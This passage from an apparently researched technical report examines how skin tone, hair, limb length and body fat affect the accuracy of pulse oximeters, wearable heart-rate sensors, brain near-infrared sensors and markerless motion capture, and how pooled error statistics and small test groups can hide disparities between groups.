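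Pologe, You and colleagues (2025), in *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, tested the mechanism with nail polish. They pumped human blood through an artificial finger and put a glass slide in the light path, either clear or coated with a polish that, like melanin, absorbs shorter wavelengths more. The polish moved the centre of the red light by about 7 nm. A commercial LED oximeter read higher through the polish, increasingly so at low saturation, while a prototype with lasers, whose red light spans less than 1 nm, showed no shift. Four of the five authors worked for the company that owns the prototype. But Blaney and Fantini (2026), in *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*, reached the same conclusion at Tufts University with a physics simulation. Under ideal lasers one calibration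 curve served every level of melanin, and under LEDs with a 50 nm band each level needed its own. (Real oximeter LEDs range from about 20 to 50 nm, so the simulated errors are probably larger than typical ones.)

The width of the LED band may not be the whole explanation. In *Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light–tissue interactions*, Al-Halawani, Qassem and Kyriacou (2024) obtained different calibration curves for light, moderate and dark skin without modelling the band. Blaney and Fantini suspect that this result may come from modelling choices, such as treating all the blood in the skin, including venous blood, as pulsing, but they acknowledge that both effects may be real and add together.

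An animal experiment is consistent with either explanation. In *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025) attached LED sensors to dark and pale patches of skin on the same pigs and lowered their oxygen levels. The red signal responded less to the falling oxygen under dark skin than under pale skin, while the infrared signal barely differed. Comparing patches on the same animal rules out differences in blood, but the final analysis used six trials in two pigs.

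Finger size can matter too. Pologe and colleagues point out that the light usually crosses the finger near the base of the nail. On a small finger it may pass just behind the cuticle, where dark skin is often much darker, but on a large finger it may pass through the nail. So two people with the same skin tone can get different errors from the same clip.

### Why green light loses signal

Most fitness watches shine green light into the wrist and measure heart rate by counting fluctuations in the light that comes back. Green light gives better heart rate readings than red during movement, but melanin absorbs more green light, as *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data* (2023) explains. The light also crosses the pigment twice, on the way in and on the way out.

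Osorio-Sanchez, May and Kyriacou (2026), in *Quantitative evaluation of skin pigmentation effects on photoplethysmography using vascular finger phantoms*, measured the loss on a silicone finger. They pumped dyed water through it at 60 beats a minute and swapped only the outer skin layer, which was 0.3 mm thick. With the light source and detector on the same side, as in a watch, the median signal-to-noise ratios in decibels were:

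| Skin layer | Green (530 nm) | Red (665 nm) | Infrared (940 nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 28.7 | 37.4 | 38.1 |
| Medium | 22.1 | 37.8 | 39.1 |
| Dark | 15.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |

Decibels are logarithmic, so the drop of 13.3 in the green column means signal power fell about 21-fold relative to noise. The researchers kept the LED current constant, but a watch can compensate by brightening its light until it reaches its maximum, though this uses more battery.

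A weak signal makes the software more likely to miss a beat or mistake noise for one, so it is likely to cause scatter, occasional wild readings and gaps. It does not in itself bias the heart rate reading upward or downward. Longer wavelengths of light help. *Sources of Inaccuracy in Photoplethysmography for Continuous Cardiovascular Monitoring* (2021) describes a wrist sensor using yellow-orange light (590 nm), which raised the signal-to-noise ratio 1.3 to 2.6 times in people with Fitzpatrick type IV skin. None of the 20 volunteers had darker skin than type IV.

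### The same misplacement on a shorter limb

Limb length affects joint angles even if software locates every landmark equally well. Take a thigh of length L and suppose the software places the knee a distance e to one side, at right angles to the thigh. The true thigh and the misplacement form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the measured thigh is its long side. The thigh therefore appears to tilt by

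angle error = arctan(e / L)

A 20 mm misplacement on a 400 mm thigh gives an angle error of arctan(20/400), or 2.9°. On a 340 mm thigh, the error is arctan(20/340), or 3.4°. For small errors, the angle is almost exactly inversely proportional to thigh length, so the same misplacement causes an error about 18% larger on a thigh that is 15% shorter.

On a straight leg, the tilts of the thigh and shank add up to 5.7° if both segments are 400 mm long and 6.7° if both are 340 mm. The error also depends on the direction in which the joints slip. The thigh's angle doesn't change if the knee slips along the line of the thigh, or if the hip and knee slip sideways by the same amount in the same direction. If they slip sideways by the same amount in opposite directions, the error is arctan(2e / L), where e is the slip at each joint and L is the length of the thigh.

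Whether shorter people get worse angles depends on whether e shrinks with L. If someone places a marker 20 mm from the right spot, e is 20 mm whatever the person's size. A pose estimator that scales every person to a standard size before looking for joints may make errors proportional to body size, which would keep e / L constant. If the error is instead a fixed number of pixels in the original video, children and people far from the camera get the largest angle errors.

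A limb can also look short because of the camera's position. Wade, Needham and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of 2D frontal and sagittal markerless motion capture*, filmed 15 healthy adults walking and compared joint angles from OpenPose, a widely used pose estimator, with angles from markers. In the front view, the standard deviation of the differences was 4.2° at the knee and 12.0° at the ankle. A foot that points at the camera covers few pixels from heel to toe, so a small error in locating either end changes the measured angle a lot. This probably explains part of the larger spread at the ankle, although OpenPose also located the front of the foot less consistently than the other joints.

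### When the reference is wrong too

The cameras that track markers for the reference measurement are very accurate. Colyer, Evans and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of the Evolution of Vision-Based Motion Analysis*, report typical errors under 2 mm for moving markers on a rigid frame. Placing markers on a person adds error because an assessor has to find each bony landmark by touch, through skin and fat, and the skin slides over the bone when the person moves. Smoothing the data does not easily remove this soft-tissue error because it has a similar frequency to the movement of the bone itself.

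X-ray video shows the bone directly, so it can be used to measure how much error soft tissue adds to marker measurements. In *Effect of the soft tissue artifact on marker measurements* (2021), the largest errors around the knee during walking were about 10° and 18 mm. The thigh markers moved most, and the results varied greatly between people. *Assessment of monocular human pose estimation models for clinical movement analysis* (2025) compared single-camera software with markers, and estimates that soft tissue causes errors in the marker measurements of about 31 mm at the hip joint centre and 3.3° in knee bend. If a pose estimator and markers differ by three degrees at the knee, the error could therefore be in either one.

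Body fat can make the reference measurement less reliable. In *3D free-hand ultrasound to register anatomical landmarks at the pelvis* (Horsak, Schwab and colleagues, 2021), one experienced assessor marked the bony points at the front of the pelvis twice, at least an hour apart, in 16 lean and 19 obese children and adolescents. The median distance between the two attempts was 6 mm in the lean group and 22 mm in the obese group. Gait software uses these points to define the position of the pelvis and often to estimate where the hip joints are, so errors in marking them affect other measurements too.

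Ultrasound narrowed the gap between the groups, with medians of 10 and 17 mm, partly because it was less repeatable than touch in lean participants. Horsak and colleagues used ultrasound to find the hip joint itself, but had to discard 11 of the 38 legs in the obese group because the joint lay too deep for a clear image. Soft tissue around the abdomen can also hide the pelvic markers from the cameras, as *An alternative technical marker set for the pelvis is more repeatable* (2013) notes.

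Heavier people do not always have worse reference data, though. *Advances in the Measurement and Interpretation of Intervertebral Motion* (2026) describes a study of 39 patients with low back pain in which the error of skin markers over the lower spine ranged from 1.7° to 23.6° but was unrelated to BMI. BMI may have been too crude a measure of the tissue over the spine. In *Repeatability of scapular motion tracking in individuals with high body mass index*, Lang and Abiara (2026) tracked the shoulder blades of nine adults with a BMI above 35 on two days. The smallest detectable change mostly stayed within the study's limit of 14° for two of the three angles but often exceeded it for the third. These results are encouraging, but they do not show that the measurements were accurate, because markers that slide the same way on both days will produce the same error each time.

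For a validation study, the difference between two systems contains the errors of both:

observed difference = system error − reference error

If the errors of a video system and a marker reference are independent, their variances add when the two are compared. Suppose the video system's error has a standard deviation of 3° in everyone, while the marker reference's error has a standard deviation of 2° in lean people and 5° in heavy people. The differences between the two systems will have a standard deviation of √(3² + 2²), or 3.6°, in the lean group and √(3² + 5²), or 5.8°, in the heavy group. The video system will therefore appear less accurate in heavy people, even though its error has the same standard deviation in both groups.

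Shared errors, by contrast, make the software look more accurate than it is. If thick tissue leads both the assessor and the software to place the hip 20 mm too far forward, the two measurements will agree perfectly, but both will be wrong. This is a particular risk when developers train the software on marker data. The threshold for acceptable error can also hide differences in accuracy between groups. Wade and colleagues judged OpenPose by whether its differences from the markers exceeded published marker errors. This test is reasonable for their participants, who averaged 73 kg and 173 cm, but it would allow larger errors in people whose markers are less accurate.

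A study can separate the two sources by measuring the reference's own error in each group, for example with X-ray video of some participants. *Technological Solutions for Human Movement Analysis in Obese Subjects* (2023), a systematic review, calls for more such work but describes the imaging methods as expensive, bulky and hard to use.

### Models that learn from examples

An oximeter's calibration line has two constants, while a pose estimator typically has millions. Training adjusts them to reduce the average error over a large set of photographs on which people have marked the joints. Suppose 1% of the photographs show a certain body type, and the error on them is three times the error on the rest. Reducing that error to match the rest would lower the overall average by only about 2%, so it would contribute little to the goal of training.

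Error tends to grow as an image becomes less like the training examples. The least accurate results are therefore not necessarily for the darkest or largest bodies, and only testing can show which groups a given model measures inaccurately. A very thin adult or a small child may be as unusual in the training set as a very heavy adult. If most of the training photographs come from sport, the software may handle a large rugby player better than an average-sized pensioner with a walking frame. Pose, clothing, lighting and camera angle also affect how closely an image resembles the training examples, and a pale person in a white coat against a white wall may be harder to outline than a dark-skinned person in the same place.

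Accuracy depends on the labels as much as on the choice of photographs. Annotators often have to estimate the positions of joints they can't see. Wade and colleagues filmed walkers from the side and compared their two legs. The differences from the marker-based measurements had a standard deviation of 4.1° for the near knee and 6.9° for the far knee, and 4.6° for the near hip and 9.5° for the far hip. Poor labels may explain some of the wider spread for the far leg, but the image also contains less information about a hidden leg, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

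In a heavy person, soft tissue obscures the near hip as well, so annotators probably have to guess its position. More photographs will average out the error if the guesses scatter at random, but if annotators consistently place the joint too high, the software will learn to do the same.

### What a pooled error can hide

How much error in one group a pooled RMSE can hide depends on the group's size. The squared errors of everyone tested are just the squared errors of the groups put together. If w is each group's share of the sample, then

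RMSE² = w₁ × RMSE₁² + w₂ × RMSE₂² + …

Suppose 90% of people have an RMSE of 2 points and 10% have an RMSE of 5. The pooled square is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 25, or 6.1, and its square root is 2.5. The device passes a limit of 3 even though the smaller group's error is far above it. The smaller the group, the more error the average can absorb:

| Group's share of the sample | Largest group RMSE that still meets a pooled limit of 3, if everyone else has 2 |
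|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 7.3 |
| 5% | 10.2 |
| 1% | 22.4 |

The formula also shows how much a result depends on who took part. In the volunteer study by Pologe and colleagues, one commercial oximeter had an RMSE of 3.96 over 93 readings from dark-skinned people and 2.33 over 95 readings from light-skinned people. The formula gives 3.24 for the whole sample, matching the reported figure. If only 15% of the readings had come from dark-skinned people, the same group errors would have produced a pooled RMSE of 2.64, and the device would have passed a limit of 3 instead of failing it.

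Small differences in error can also cause large differences in harm when a decision depends on a threshold. Benner and colleagues modeled oximeter errors as normally distributed, using pooled mean errors of 1.16 points for Black patients and 0.44 for white patients, with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80. In their model, when the oximeter reads 94%, the chance that the true saturation is below 88% is 14% for Black patients, twice the 7% for white patients.

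### Uncertainty in small groups

Reporting each group separately reveals such gaps only if the groups are large enough. Suppose a study finds an RMSE of 2.0 in a group, with one reading per person and normally distributed errors that average zero. The 95% confidence interval for the true RMSE depends heavily on the number of people:

| People in the group | 95% confidence interval for the RMSE |
|---|---|
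| 2 | 1.0 to 12.6 |
| 6 | 1.3 to 4.4 |
| 24 | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| 100 | 1.8 to 2.3 |

The first two rows are realistic. Pologe and colleagues report that the 2017 international standard for oximeters requires at least two darkly pigmented people among ten or more, and that a 2025 draft would require six among at least 24. With six people, the true error could be well above 3 even if the measured error is 2.0.

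Taking more readings from each person helps less than it seems to, because one person's errors resemble each other. With N readings in total, m per person, and a correlation of ρ between the errors of the same person, the number of independent readings that would estimate the mean error equally well is roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The 93 readings from dark-skinned volunteers came from nine people, or about ten each. If the correlation between readings from the same person (ρ) were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 16 independent readings.

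Comparing two groups adds the uncertainty of both. With a standard deviation of 2 points in each group and 100 people split 90 to 10, the 95% margin on the difference in mean error is about ±1.3 points. An even split narrows it to ±0.8. Intersectional subgroups, which combine two or more traits, are even smaller. If 10% of a sample has dark skin, 10% is over 70 and the traits are unrelated, a study of 100 people will include on average one person with both. A study this small may find no significant difference between groups even if one exists.

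### When a narrow test is enough

A narrow test generalises if the measurement is insensitive to the trait that the sample lacked. For joint angles, for example, testers don't need to vary limb mass itself, though they may need to vary the soft tissue that comes with it. A test can also generalise if the trait's effect is small enough for the intended use. The 20 mm misplacement produced an error of 2.9° on the longer thigh and 3.4° on the shorter one, and a clinic that tolerates 5° could accept both. If error changes smoothly with a trait, testing both ends of the range gives good evidence about the people in between, but little about anyone beyond the ends.

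Heart rate is a useful test of the first condition because a watch needs the timing of the pulses, not their exact strength. *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality* (Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025) compared three wearables with a chest strap on 28 healthy adults who rested and rode a stationary bicycle. Skin tone did not predict the error of the Apple or Garmin watch. The error of the SlateSafety armband was only about one beat per minute larger on the darkest skin than on the lightest.

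But the insensitivity lasts only while the signal is strong enough for the software to find the pulses. The ten participants with the darkest skin were 36% of the sample but produced 56 to 62% of the extreme errors on each device, and the researchers removed extreme errors before analysing accuracy. The same people accounted for half of the Apple watch's unexplained missing data and 85% of the armband's. Cycling also keeps the wrists fairly still, so the result may not hold for running.

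An accuracy result is also specific to one version of a device. During the study, Garmin and SlateSafety sent out a total of five software updates, which the researchers could not decline.

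## Laboratory tests of light-based sensors across skin tones

The best evidence on how skin tone affects an oximeter comes from laboratories, where researchers can set the oxygen level in a volunteer's blood and keep most other conditions constant. The standard test is the controlled desaturation study, which Movano used for its ring.

### How a desaturation study works

Most laboratories follow similar steps. The timings below come from Leeb and colleagues' tests of fingertip oximeters at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

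1. A clinician places a thin tube in an artery at the volunteer's wrist, and staff put the oximeters on randomly chosen fingers.
2. The volunteer keeps still and breathes a gas mixture. An operator lowers its oxygen and adjusts its carbon dioxide, because people short of oxygen breathe harder and would otherwise exhale too much carbon dioxide.
3. The operator brings the blood to a chosen saturation between 100% and 70% and holds it there. Reaching a stable plateau takes one to five minutes.
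4. A computer estimates how fast the saturation is still changing. If the change would reach 1.5 points within a minute, a red light tells the staff not to take a sample.
5. Once the level is steady, the staff draw blood and note what each oximeter shows. The people who write down the readings don't know the blood result.
6. An analyser measures the oxygen saturation of the blood, which serves as the reference.

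One descent takes about 20 minutes. The plateaus matter because blood takes time to travel from the lungs to the finger. If saturation falls by 6 points a minute and the finger lags by 20 seconds, a perfect oximeter will read 2 points too high, compared with half a point if saturation falls by 1.5 points a minute. Without plateaus, a group with colder hands and slower circulation could show a disparity unrelated to skin tone.

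### From the ward to the laboratory

In one of the first studies to report a disparity, Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin in 1990 compared oximeter readings with blood samples from 54 patients on ventilators. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* records that 29 were Black and 25 were white, and that skin tone was judged by eye. Errors of more than 4 percentage points were more common in the Black patients (27%) than in the white patients (11%). But very sick people also differ in blood pressure, temperature and medication, any of which can disturb a reading.

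Other early results were mixed. The same review lists a study of 152 people in which one of two oximeters was more accurate in Black patients, and a study of 21 heart-surgery patients that found no significant difference. Only four of those 21 had dark skin, so the second study provides very little evidence either way.

Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus (2005), in *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation*, tested three finger oximeters on 11 dark-skinned and 10 light-skinned volunteers. When arterial saturation was between 60% and 70%, the devices read on average 3.6 points too high on dark skin and 0.4 points too high on light skin. The gap between the groups was 2.4 points for the Nonin device, 3.4 for the Novametrix and 4.3 for the Nellcor. Dark skin shifted the readings upwards but did not scatter them more widely, which is the effect melanin would have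 by filtering red light.

The shift grew roughly in proportion to the fall in oxygen saturation, so the largest errors occurred at low saturations that doctors try hard to prevent. Above 80% saturation, the mean error on dark skin was at most 0.9 percentage points, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation.

The same researchers then looked at the sensor. In *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation*, Feiner, Severinghaus and Bickler (2007) tested 36 volunteers with a range of skin tones, using three monitors with both a reusable clip and a disposable adhesive sensor. The mean errors for all volunteers, at saturations of 70% to 80%, were:

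| Monitor | Clip sensor | Adhesive sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Masimo Radical | +2.6 | −1.6 |
| Nellcor N-595 | +2.6 | +3.6 |
| Nonin 9700 | −0.6 | +2.4 |

Changing the sensor on the Masimo monitor changed its mean error by 4.2 points, about as much as the largest difference between skin tones in the 2005 study. Dark skin raised the readings further at low saturation, more so with adhesive sensors than with clips. In dark-skinned volunteers, the instruments' readings could differ by up to 10 points. A test result therefore applies only to the monitor and sensor tested, and a hospital that switches to a cheaper sensor can't assume that the result still holds.

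### Eleven devices, and then thirty-four

Both of those studies came from the UCSF group. John Severinghaus founded the group's Hypoxia Laboratory in 1958, and APSF's *The Open Oximetry Project* describes how the laboratory now tests devices for that project. The results therefore share a consistent method, but much of the independent laboratory evidence comes from one place.

For that project, Leeb and colleagues tested 11 fingertip oximeters, nine of which cost under $60, and a tabletop Nellcor monitor. They divided their 34 volunteers into thirds by individual typology angle, measured on the back of the fingertip. The table gives mean errors for four of the devices, first for the lightest third and then for the darkest.

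| Device | Saturation 70–80% | 80–90% | 90–100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nellcor tabletop monitor | 0.4 / 3.0 | 1.0 / 1.7 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Nonin Onyx Vantage 9590 | 0.5 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 0.1 / −0.2 |
| Masimo MightySat | 0.3 / 4.0 | 0.6 / 2.4 | −0.1 / 1.6 |
| Zacurate 500C | 0.1 / −3.6 | 1.8 / 1.0 | 0.3 / 0.7 |

In the first three rows, the gap widens as oxygen falls, repeating the 2005 pattern. The MightySat's pooled RMSE also obscures a larger error in one subgroup. Over everyone and every saturation it was 2.1 points, within the FDA's 3-point limit for clip-on devices, but in the darkest third at 70% to 80% saturation it was 4.3, based on just 16 readings. The Zacurate read too low on dark skin in the same range, but its main fault was scatter, with an RMSE of 10.8 points.

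Five of the 11 devices exceeded the 3-point limit overall, including two that the FDA had cleared for sale. Nine devices according to the paper's abstract, or ten according to its results, did worse in the darkest third than in the lightest. The Biolight M70 was an exception at 70% to 80% saturation, where its RMSE was 6.6 points in the lightest third and 5.2 in the darkest. A buyer who looked only for a small disparity could choose a device that is inaccurate for all skin tones.

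These gaps probably understate the problem for people with very dark skin, because Leeb and colleagues had to put everyone with a typology angle below 2° in the darkest third to get three groups of similar size. The usual cut-off for dark skin is −30°.

Even small errors matter near a treatment threshold. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) uses the Open Oximetry data to count oximeter readings of 90% or more when arterial saturation was below 90%. These made up 6.6% of observations in people with light skin, 6.2% in people with medium skin and 18.9% in people with dark skin. These percentages are a poor guide to hospital rates, because the laboratory deliberately keeps volunteers at low saturations. The roughly threefold difference in odds is more informative, and it was similar with oximeter thresholds of 88% and 92%.

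Researchers no longer expect all oximeters to perform alike on dark skin. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* compared 34 oximeters using cohorts of at least 24 people, at least a quarter of them dark-skinned, and measured skin color with both the Monk scale and a spectrophotometer. The researchers hypothesized that some devices would not read higher on dark skin than on light, but that few would pass the rules the FDA was planning. UCSF has also questioned the belief, common since 2020, that all oximeters are faulty on dark skin.

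### Devices that showed little or no disparity

The clearest result of this kind comes from a manufacturer. Barker and Wilson (2022), in *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, analysed desaturation tests of Masimo's RD SET hospital sensors on 75 volunteers. The mean error was −0.20 points in Black volunteers and −0.05 in white volunteers, with nearly the same scatter. Both researchers were Masimo executives, and they used existing company data. Still, they offer a reasonable explanation: Masimo says it calibrates with nearly equal numbers of light-skinned and dark-skinned people, which would centre the calibration between the groups.

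This doesn't contradict the poor MightySat figures. The MightySat is a different Masimo product, and Leeb and colleagues grouped people by measured skin colour, while Barker and Wilson grouped them by self-reported race.

In a volunteer test by Pologe and colleagues, ordinary LED oximeters read higher on dark skin than on light skin, and the gap grew as oxygen fell. Readings from their prototype laser device hardly differed between skin tones. At low saturation, the laser device read slightly higher on light skin, which they suggest was due to either chance or a weaker signal through dark skin.

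Tufts University's ChromaSense pulse oximeter adapts to the wearer's skin colour. The university's *New Pulse Oximeter Adapts to Skin Color* reports that a test at UCSF found no visible skin-tone effect between 70% and 100% oxygen saturation and an accuracy within 2.87 points, which just meets the FDA's limit. If that figure is the root-mean-square error, several of the older devices in the UCSF test were more accurate overall, and ChromaSense's advantage would be its consistency across skin tones.

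### When the pulse in the finger is weak

Cold, shock and some drugs narrow the blood vessels in the fingers. Oximeters report the strength of the pulse as a perfusion index:

perfusion index = 100 × AC infrared / DC infrared

A perfusion index of 1 means that the pulsing part of the infrared light is 1% of the steady part. Low perfusion and dark skin both shrink the pulsing signal the oximeter measures. If pigment lets through a fifth of the light and a cold hand has a fifth of the usual pulse, the signal is one twenty-fifth of its normal size, and any fixed electronic noise is 25 times as large relative to the signal.

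Gudelunas, Lipnick and colleagues (2024) looked for this interaction in 146 healthy volunteers, each wearing a Masimo and a Nellcor device at the same time. They counted a case of low oxygen as missed if the device read 92% to 96% while arterial saturation was below 88%. *Identifying performance differences between two pulse oximetry systems* reports that, in dark-skinned volunteers with low perfusion, 30.2% of Masimo readings and 7.9% of Nellcor readings met this definition. Medtronic (2026), which makes the Nellcor line, cites the study in its own favour.

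Masimo disputes the finding. Sharma, Barker and colleagues (2024), in *Racial effects on masimo pulse oximetry*, point out that Gudelunas and colleagues used discontinued models and took Masimo readings from the ear as well as the finger, but Nellcor readings only from the finger. They also question whether the two makers' perfusion indices are comparable. They then split the data from Masimo's 75 volunteers at a perfusion index of 1:

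| Group | Mean error, index above 1 | Mean error, index of 1 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Black volunteers | −0.26 | +0.19 |
| White volunteers | −0.12 | +0.91 |

Readings rose slightly at low perfusion in both groups, with the larger rise in white volunteers. None of the low-perfusion readings met Gudelunas and colleagues' definition of a missed case of low oxygen.

The criticisms of the earlier study are fair, but Masimo's data are a weak test of the interaction. The staff warmed the volunteers' arms or bodies and never cooled anyone. Only 12 Black volunteers had readings with both low perfusion and a saturation below 90%. If a fifth of people were prone to large errors under those conditions, there would be about a 7% chance that a random group of 12 included none of them.

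*Identifying performance differences between two pulse oximetry systems* used a simulator instead of a finger and found no link between perfusion and error, which it attributes partly to the nature of simulator testing. This result therefore can't settle whether low perfusion worsens the skin-tone problem. It probably does on some devices, but how much, and whether current Masimo sensors are affected, is still unknown.

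### Heart rate on the wrist

Heart-rate tests are easier to run than blood-oxygen tests because participants don't have to breathe low-oxygen air and the reference is a chest strap or an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical signal. *Skin Pigmentation Influence on Pulse Oximetry Accuracy* reports that when Fallow and colleagues compared colours of light, they got the best signal from green at rest and from green or blue in motion, across all skin types. Green did well even though melanin absorbs more green light than red, which might be expected to make watches less accurate on dark skin.

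*Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors* (Bent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020), the best-known direct test, found no significant difference in accuracy between skin tones. Its 53 participants spanned the six Fitzpatrick skin types and wore consumer and research devices while they sat, breathed deeply, walked and typed. An ECG supplied the true heart rate. Accuracy differed between devices and activities, and error was on average 30% higher during activity than at rest.

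Movement affected accuracy more than skin tone did in this study. But the 53 participants were split into six groups, with only about nine people in each. If a device's average error varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 beats per minute, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups of nine is also about 5 beats per minute. A large disparity between skin tones is therefore unlikely, but the study could have missed a modest one.

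Shcherbina and colleagues (2017) tested seven wrist devices on 60 volunteers and found larger errors in people with darker skin, in people with a higher body mass index, and during walking. Koerber and colleagues (2022) reviewed ten studies with a total of 469 participants, and four reported significantly lower accuracy on darker skin.

The studies may disagree partly because they treat bad data differently. Mulholland and colleagues found almost no effect of skin tone on the readings they analysed, but people with the darkest skin had more than their share of the extreme errors and missing data. A missing reading is only a nuisance to someone checking a watch during a run, but in a study that uses watches to detect irregular heartbeats, more frequent gaps in dark-skinned people's data could lead to missed cases.

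### Light through hair

Near-infrared sensors on the head add hair to the problem. They send light of roughly 700 to 900 nanometres into the scalp and collect the small part that comes back out a few centimetres away. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses a cap of such sensors to follow blood oxygen as parts of the brain become active. For each wavelength the software calculates

change in optical density = −log₁₀(I / I₀)

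where I is the light at the detector now and I₀ is the light at the start. Pigment and motionless hair reduce I and I₀ by the same factor, so they cancel out of the ratio, much as melanin cancels in an oximeter with a single wavelength.

Losing light to hair and pigment makes the measurement noisier. If they block half the light at the source and half of what remains at the detector, a quarter gets through. The signal-to-noise ratio then falls by a factor of two if the noise comes from the randomness of light itself, and by a factor of four if it comes from the electronics. Brain activity may change the light by only a percent or so, and a few strands of hair sliding under a sensor can easily change it by as much.

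Thick, dark hair is a practical obstacle even where the average reading is right. Khan and colleagues (2012) made sensors with fine bristles that reach the scalp between the hairs. In 17 volunteers with varied hair, these sensors picked up stronger signals than flat ones did. Kwasa and colleagues (2023), in *Demographic reporting and phenotypic exclusion in fNIRS*, warn that when researchers leave out people with weak signals, they exclude people with thick, dark hair and dark skin from the published results.

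Anaesthetists use cerebral oximeters to monitor the brain's oxygen supply during surgery. The sensors sit on the forehead, where they mostly avoid hair. But they report a saturation level rather than a change from baseline, so pigment that absorbs one wavelength more than another can shift the reading. Sun and colleagues (2015) found lower readings in African American heart-surgery patients than in white ones, whereas finger oximeters tend to read too high on darker skin. The study had no blood samples from the brain for comparison, so some of the gap could reflect a real difference in oxygen levels.

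### The oximeters cleared in 2026

Several makers won FDA clearance for new oximetry products in 2026. This clearance means the agency considers a product substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It does not establish that the product works equally well on every skin tone. Public information about performance across skin tones comes mostly from the companies' own statements.

In January, Medtronic reported three desaturation studies of a Nellcor system with its new Nell-EQ processor, which the FDA had cleared by June. The 71 participants were aged 20 to 46. On the Monk scale, 32 had light skin, 19 medium and 20 dark. The root-mean-square error ranged from 1.33 to 1.69 percentage points depending on the sensor, and the highest upper confidence limit was 1.93.

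Medtronic's announcement doesn't give the error for each skin-tone group, but the pooled figure limits how large the error can be in the worst group. If 28% of the readings came from dark-skinned people and everyone else had an RMSE of 1.2, a pooled RMSE of 1.69 would put the dark-skinned group at about 2.5, twice the error of the others but still within the 3-point limit. The real gap may be much smaller, and Medtronic could show this by publishing the group figures.

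Philips (2026) reports an overall RMSE of 1.6 points for its new clip sensor and a difference in accuracy of less than half a point between light and dark skin. The company cites internal data and doesn't give the number of volunteers. The comparison covers only saturations from 85% to 100%, where most treatment decisions fall. It leaves out the range from 70% to 80%, where the UCSF tests found the widest gaps.

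According to the FDA's public file (2026), Philips slightly moved the light source and detector, used a more opaque material and switched to a calibration curve from its other sensors. The file describes one single-centre study of healthy adults and confirms an overall RMSE of 3 points or less, but it doesn't break the results down by skin tone. Philips told MedTech Dive that its older sensors had also proved accurate when it re-examined them after the COVID-19 pandemic.

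Masimo (2026) followed in October with the clearance of a technology called smartSET.

### Healthy people at rest

The volunteers in these studies were mostly young and healthy. Those in Leeb and colleagues' study had a median age of 26.5, and people with obesity, lung disease or heart disease were excluded. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers did not have the swollen tissue, anaemia or inherited blood disorders that doctors see in critically ill patients. Sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, is far more common in people of African descent, so leaving it out could hide a disparity unrelated to pigment.

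*Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device* notes that tests on healthy volunteers do not show how accurate the device is for people with poor circulation in the hands from low blood pressure, Raynaud's disease or the arterial damage common in diabetes. Its tests also stopped at about 70% saturation, so they did not measure accuracy below that level.

Desaturation studies also hold oxygen steady before each comparison, but a patient's oxygen can fall quickly, and the patient may be shivering or moving. Researchers can't ethically lower the oxygen of someone already ill, so to study dark skin, cold hands and low oxygen together in sick people, they have to collect readings in settings where the three occur together, as the English study did with 11,018 pairs of measurements from intensive-care patients.

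## Controlled tests of motion capture across body types

Motion capture laboratories, like oximetry laboratories, tend to test their systems on small groups of healthy, mostly young volunteers. *Accuracy and Validity of 3D Markerless Motion Capture Compared to Marker-Based Systems* (Chougule, Dowsett and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies that compared markerless software with markers while people jumped and landed. Sports doctors hope to use such software to screen athletes for the risk of knee-ligament injury. The studies had 298 participants in total, but 127 were teenage girls in a single study, and nine of the other ten studies had between 11 and 20 people each.

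Varcin and Boocock (2025), in *The accuracy, validity and reliability of Theia3D markerless motion capture*, found a wider mix of participants in 16 studies of Theia3D, a commercial program that combines video from several cameras. Of the 303 participants, 123 were children, and 66 of the children had a medical condition, usually cerebral palsy. The samples were still small, with 8 to 45 people each, and three studies gave no information about who took part.

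Individual studies can be even smaller. *Smartphone-Based Estimation of Ground Reaction Forces and Lower-Limb Kinematics During Functional Tasks* (2026) tested OpenCap, a free program that works from smartphone videos, on one healthy adult with a BMI of 24.8 doing stairs, squats and lunges. A test on one person can show whether the software works for a task such as climbing stairs, but not which people's movements it measures well.

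Two studies describe their participants' bodies in more detail. In *The inter-trial and inter-session reliability of Theia3D-derived markerless gait analysis*, Augustine, Foster and colleagues (2025) recorded 22 adults walking on two days, in tight and in loose clothing. In *Validity of Markerless Motion Capture System and Its Correlation with Physical Characteristics*, Bak, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors in hip angles depended on body size.

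| Source | People | Age | BMI | Limits for angle error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chougule and colleagues | 298 in 11 studies | Most studies average 20 to 30 | Not summarised | Up to 5° acceptable, 5–10° for screening only |
| Varcin and Boocock | 303 in 16 studies | 180 adults, 123 children | Not summarised | Under 3° excellent, 3–7° reasonable, over 7° poor |
| Augustine and colleagues | 22 | 25 on average | 22 on average | Under 2° acceptable, 2–5° reasonable, over 5° a concern |
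| Bak and colleagues | 11 | 24 on average | 16.5 to 28.7 | 2–5° |

The limits in the last column differ. An error of 6° is reasonable on Varcin and Boocock's scale, adequate only for rough screening on the scale of Chougule and colleagues, and outside the limit that Bak and colleagues used. Augustine and colleagues trace the 2 to 5° band to a 2009 review of how much marker-based gait measurements vary when a laboratory repeats them. The band is therefore a limit on repeatability, and repeatable measurements can still be inaccurate.

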